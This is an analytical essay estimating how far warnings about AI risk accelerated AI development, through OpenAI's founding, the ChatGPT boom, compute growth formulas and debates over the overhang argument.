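Some people worry that warnings about AI will slow it down too much. In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) accept that AI can pose real threats, but argue that extreme language crowds out careful debate and leads politicians to adopt rules that "could chill or cancel beneficial innovation". Their examples include Yudkowsky's proposal for an international ban on large training runs, which governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data centre if necessary.

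The best evidence for this view comes from nuclear power. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the reactors countries didn't build after Chernobyl would have prevented enough air pollution to save 318 million years of life. The total depends on a doubtful count of 389 missing reactors, and they caution against taking it literally. AI Impacts cites more modest figures for Germany, where closing half the country's reactors added about $3.4 billion a year in running costs and climate damage and led to about 1,100 extra deaths a year from air pollution. The reduction in nuclear waste and accident risk was worth about $0.2 billion a year.

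Regulators tend to make this kind of mistake because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong, but hardly anyone notices the benefits lost when they refuse something. Caution can even reduce safety. After Chernobyl, democracies kept old reactors running past their planned retirement dates, and Makarin and colleagues found that such reactors have more accidents.

The comparison with AI depends on how bad the worst outcome could be. Several nuclear accidents have happened, and people know roughly how much harm they did. Suppose delaying AI by a year would cause a million deaths because new medicines arrived later. Even counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 1 in 8,000. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or that researchers would waste the extra year, would see no benefit to weigh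 against those deaths.

Fear can also restrict a technology's useful applications without restricting its dangerous ones, as it did with American nuclear reactors and warheads. The European Union's main AI law, the AI Act, covers medical devices and hiring software but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

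## How large the effect could be

Warnings have so far led to mild restrictions and little new government spending. If they changed the pace of AI much, they probably did so earlier, through the companies that people who read them founded and funded. Nobody has measured that effect, but one can estimate its size under different assumptions. Evidence about what Google and others were already doing makes some of those assumptions more plausible than others.

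### What an estimate needs

Estimating how much the publicity sped up AI development requires judging what would have happened to each company or programme without it. Altman and Musk might have started OpenAI even without the warnings, out of fear of Google, so it isn't enough to imagine history without OpenAI. The estimate also needs a measure of progress, such as the date when AI reaches a certain test score or the computing power available to train it.

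The effect of the warnings is hard to separate from that of other causes at the time. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Investment in AI grew over the next few years, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence* and chips were getting cheaper. One way to judge how much the warnings mattered is to look at developers who ignored them. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013 under Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed the idea that AI could wipe out humanity. AlexNet was evidently enough to attract large companies, though they might not have invested in very large language models as early as OpenAI did.

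ChatGPT's success causes the same problem for later years. Google had told some of its AI researchers to prioritize a response to ChatGPT, according to an internal memo described by Fortune (2023). Google was reacting to a competitor's product, so its spending counts as an effect of safety publicity only if that publicity led to OpenAI's founding.

Estimates for different causes can't simply be added. If two founders would each have stayed out of a company without the other, removing either one removes the whole company, so their separate effects add up to twice the company's effect. Similarly, if OpenAI's founders needed both the warnings and the fear of Google to start it, the estimate for each cause includes OpenAI's entire effect.

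### From computing power to months

Computing power is the easiest resource to convert into time. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, from a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the total available to developers grows at the same rate. If something multiplies it once by a factor x, developers reach any given level earlier by

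months gained = 12 × ln(x) / ln(2.5)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A 30% increase (x = 1.3) gains about 3.4 months and a doubling about 9. The formula also works for cuts, and a 30% cut costs about 4.7 months.

The faster a resource is already growing, the less time an extra 30% gains, so the estimate depends on which growth rate one uses. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's spending on computing was growing 3-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* put the growth in computing used to train notable models at about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

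| Growth per year | Gain from 30% more | Gain from a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 3.4 months | 9.1 months |
| 3-fold | 2.9 months | 7.6 months |
| 4.1-fold | 2.2 months | 5.9 months |

The formula leaves out improvements in algorithms. If these made each chip three times as useful every year, combined growth would be 7.5-fold a year, and doubling the number of chips would gain only about four months. But the formula also leaves out the talented researchers whom publicity can attract and who improve the algorithms.

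The estimate also assumes that the extra resources keep growing with everything else. If a new company added 30% to the total number of chips once and then stopped buying, its chips would add only 12% a year later, when the rest had grown 2.5-fold. That is equal to about a month and a half of growth. A lasting change in the growth rate would matter more. If publicity raised the rate from 2.5-fold to 3-fold a year, developers would get five years' worth of growth in about four years and two months. When chips are scarce, a new buyer may get chips that another developer would have bought, which adds nothing to the total.

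By this measure, the government programmes that followed the warnings have had almost no effect. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer had about 1.6% as many processors as Meta expected to own, so it would have put even Meta only six days ahead. If the US government had spent all of the Genesis Mission's $5 billion on improving AI in a single year, it would have gained about two days.

The formula's result is close to a guess that Paul Christiano made in early 2023. In the comments on his *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, estimated that ChatGPT had added $10 billion to a total AI investment of perhaps $200–500 billion. Christiano thought that an increase of 2–5% might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and the formula gives one to three. For the whole effect of releasing ChatGPT, Christiano guessed one to four weeks and Habryka eight to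 sixteen. Habryka expected the new money to go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and thought ChatGPT might have greatly affected the race between companies.

### If OpenAI had started late, or never

Much of OpenAI's early influence came from showing how far language models improve with size. *Drivers of large language model diffusion* (Cottier, 2022) used three methods to estimate how early GPT-3 arrived. The average trend in training compute implied that a model that size would appear 25 months after GPT-3 did. The gap fell to 2 months after accounting for the fact that the largest models are usually well ahead of the average. A researcher who had trained large language models thought GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories in that direction about a year early. Cottier weighted these estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, for a combined estimate of 11 months, with a 90% confidence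 interval of 5 to 17.

The three answers are so far apart that the result depends heavily on the weights. The trend also included OpenAI's own earlier models, so without OpenAI the wait might have been longer. Still, Geoffrey Irving told Cottier that DeepMind's staff had started scaling up language models soon after he joined in October 2019, and that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Cottier's best guess was that knowing about GPT-3 sped up such work at Google and DeepMind by six months, with a range of 1 to 18 months. Irving had come from OpenAI, however, so DeepMind's early start wasn't independent of OpenAI either.

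Google also had a chatbot years before ChatGPT. According to Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google researchers described a chatbot called Meena in 2020 and later developed it into LaMDA, but executives refused to release it, saying at least once that it didn't meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. Gaurav Nemade, LaMDA's first product manager, told Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor* that the company feared bad publicity and remembered Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users had provoked into supporting Hitler. Worries about AI's harms therefore held Google back, but these mostly concerned bias and embarrassment rather than extinction.

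Two of the developers of Google's chatbot, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, left the company in 2021 out of frustration and released a chatbot through their own company in 2022. Without OpenAI, somebody else would probably have started the boom, though perhaps a year or more later.

If Altman and Musk had founded OpenAI three years later, in December 2018, GPT-3 would probably have been delayed by less than three years, because others were working on the technology too. By then Google had published the Transformer, the type of neural network that GPT-3 uses. The real OpenAI took 23 months to get from its first GPT model to GPT-3. At that speed, the late OpenAI would have reached GPT-3 in November 2020, six months behind. If it had been slower, another developer would probably have got there first, so Cottier's range of 5 to 17 months is a reasonable guess at the delay.

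If nobody had founded OpenAI, the delay could have been longer, because Google might not have released its chatbot. Allowing up to another year for that gives a delay of 5 to 29 months.

The size of the 2023 boom suggests that an extra year is a reasonable upper limit. Epoch AI estimates that quarterly additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold that year, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. If they would otherwise have grown 2.5-fold, the boom made them 2.4 times as large, which the formula converts into about eleven and a half months. That would be the loss if the boom had never happened. If it had only come later, the loss would have been smaller, because developers would then have made up some of the difference. Christiano argued that people would have noticed how good language models were by the time GPT-4 came out. OpenAI released GPT-4 less than four months after ChatGPT, but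 neither would have existed without OpenAI.

Developers might also have made up some of the lost time by using cheaper chips and knowledge gained in the meantime. The table shows the size of the effect if they recovered none, half or 90% of the delay.

| Scenario | None recovered | Half recovered | 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starts on time without the warnings | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OpenAI starts three years late | 5–17 months | 2.5–8.5 months | 0.5–1.7 months |
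| Nobody founds OpenAI | 5–29 months | 2.5–14.5 months | 0.5–2.9 months |

These are delays caused by OpenAI's absence, so they count as an effect of the warnings only if OpenAI depended on them. Suppose there is an even chance that nobody would have founded OpenAI without the warnings, and that otherwise it would have started on time. If developers recovered half of the 17-month delay at the middle of the last row's range, 8.5 months would remain, and the expected acceleration would be 0.5 × 8.5, or a little over four months.

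*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, removes much more from history. In its scenario, nobody takes AGI seriously, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never exist. Language models spread quietly through offices in 2025, and companies discover the benefits of scale years late. By about 2027, they have nearly caught up with the forecasts in *AI 2027*, with fewer precautions. The essay includes the caveat that "none of this is evidence". Its rapid catch-up depends on a European supplier of chipmaking machines having licensed its technology to other companies, so that chip production can expand quickly. Without that licensing, the delay might have lasted much longer.

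### Whether early progress slows later progress

The argument that developers recover lost time relies on the idea of an overhang, meaning unused potential for progress that people can use up quickly once they try. Christiano set it out in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), writing about agents that use a language model to carry out a task in several steps. He argued that if people neglect agents for now, the easy improvements will still be there when investment arrives, and progress will then be sudden. Investing early would use up those improvements, so later progress would be slower.

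Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents would slow it by half a day later on, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days reasonable. He also thought an extra day was worth about twice as much once AI was very powerful, because researchers could study the dangerous systems directly and governments would be paying attention. On those figures, the half day gained later is worth as much as the day lost.

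Christiano didn't think all early progress gives time back. Bringing every kind of progress forward by a day must bring AGI forward by exactly a day, so the average amount given back is zero. If early work on agents gives time back, some other kind of progress must do the opposite, and he thought more and better computing hardware did. A new chip factory, for example, makes the next expansion easier. Publicity that led people to build chip factories could therefore have sped up AI development more in the end than it did at first.

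Ngo thinks people at AI companies used the overhang argument as an excuse. In *What just happened?* he starts from the simplest view of progress, that doing something earlier lets people do more later. He complains of a "bottleneck of the gaps", in which people who want to speed up one part of AI development assume that some other part will limit overall progress. Once they have found reasons to speed up algorithms, investment and public understanding, hardly anything is left that could be the bottleneck.

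Hardware is usually named as the bottleneck, but Ngo points out that AI has drawn enormous amounts of capital into hardware. Investment in AI accounted for 39% of America's real economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. He adds that many safety researchers now take seriously the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself through better software alone. Ngo doesn't expect this, but if it happened, a shortage of chips would give little protection, and work meant to reduce the hardware overhang would only have made the danger arrive sooner.

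History gives the overhang argument little support. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that had leapt ahead after a pause and found none. A follow-up discussion identified land speed records as a partial exception, though the rapid gains didn't last. One reader objected on AI Impacts that progress in other technologies is usually limited by research into the technology itself, whereas progress in AI may be limited by computing power, which gets cheaper even if AI developers stop. This objection is fair and suggests that some recovery is likely.

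The growth figures fit both views. Additions to computing capacity grew more slowly after the 2023 boom, as expected if the boom had used up the easy gains. But growth of 2.5-fold a year is still fast, and nobody knows what it would have been without the boom. Christiano's half a day is probably too generous for the boom that ChatGPT started, because customers rushing to buy chips gave manufacturers a strong reason to build more factories.

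### What a new warning could add

Early investors in AI safety companies could make a large difference with sums that would be trivial to those companies now. Anthropic's first large funding round raised $124 million. By the third quarter of 2026, the company was spending almost $10 billion a quarter on computing and infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, it would spend the entire first round in just over a day.

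Large companies also have less idle money that a warning could draw into AI. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The companies can still borrow, but a warning about extinction gives lenders little reason to expect more profit. Christiano argued in 2023 that exciting more people about AI would have less and less effect, because those pushing hardest were running short of chips, money and trained scientists. They also knew more about the models than outsiders did, so public information was least likely to change their plans.

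A government could still add a lot. If AI investment reaches the projected level of about $800 billion in 2027, a crash programme would have to spend about $240 billion a year to increase it by 30%. That would gain 3.4 months if all the money bought additional computing power, but only about 1.8 months if half of it bought chips that private companies would otherwise have used.

Redirecting existing chips might be quicker than making new ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* shows that much of the world's AI computing power is outside the leading laboratories. A government worried about a rival could order cloud companies to give one developer priority, and doubling that developer's computing power would save it up to nine months. A warning that a rival had secretly pulled ahead would be more likely to prompt such an order than an essay on the danger of extinction.

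A new warning could also speed up development if it revealed a method. AI's power was already well known by 2026, but a detailed account of how a model had learned to improve its own training could save competitors months of experiments. Describing the danger without the method would avoid most of that effect, though competitors might still take less care if they concluded that others were close to self-improving AI.
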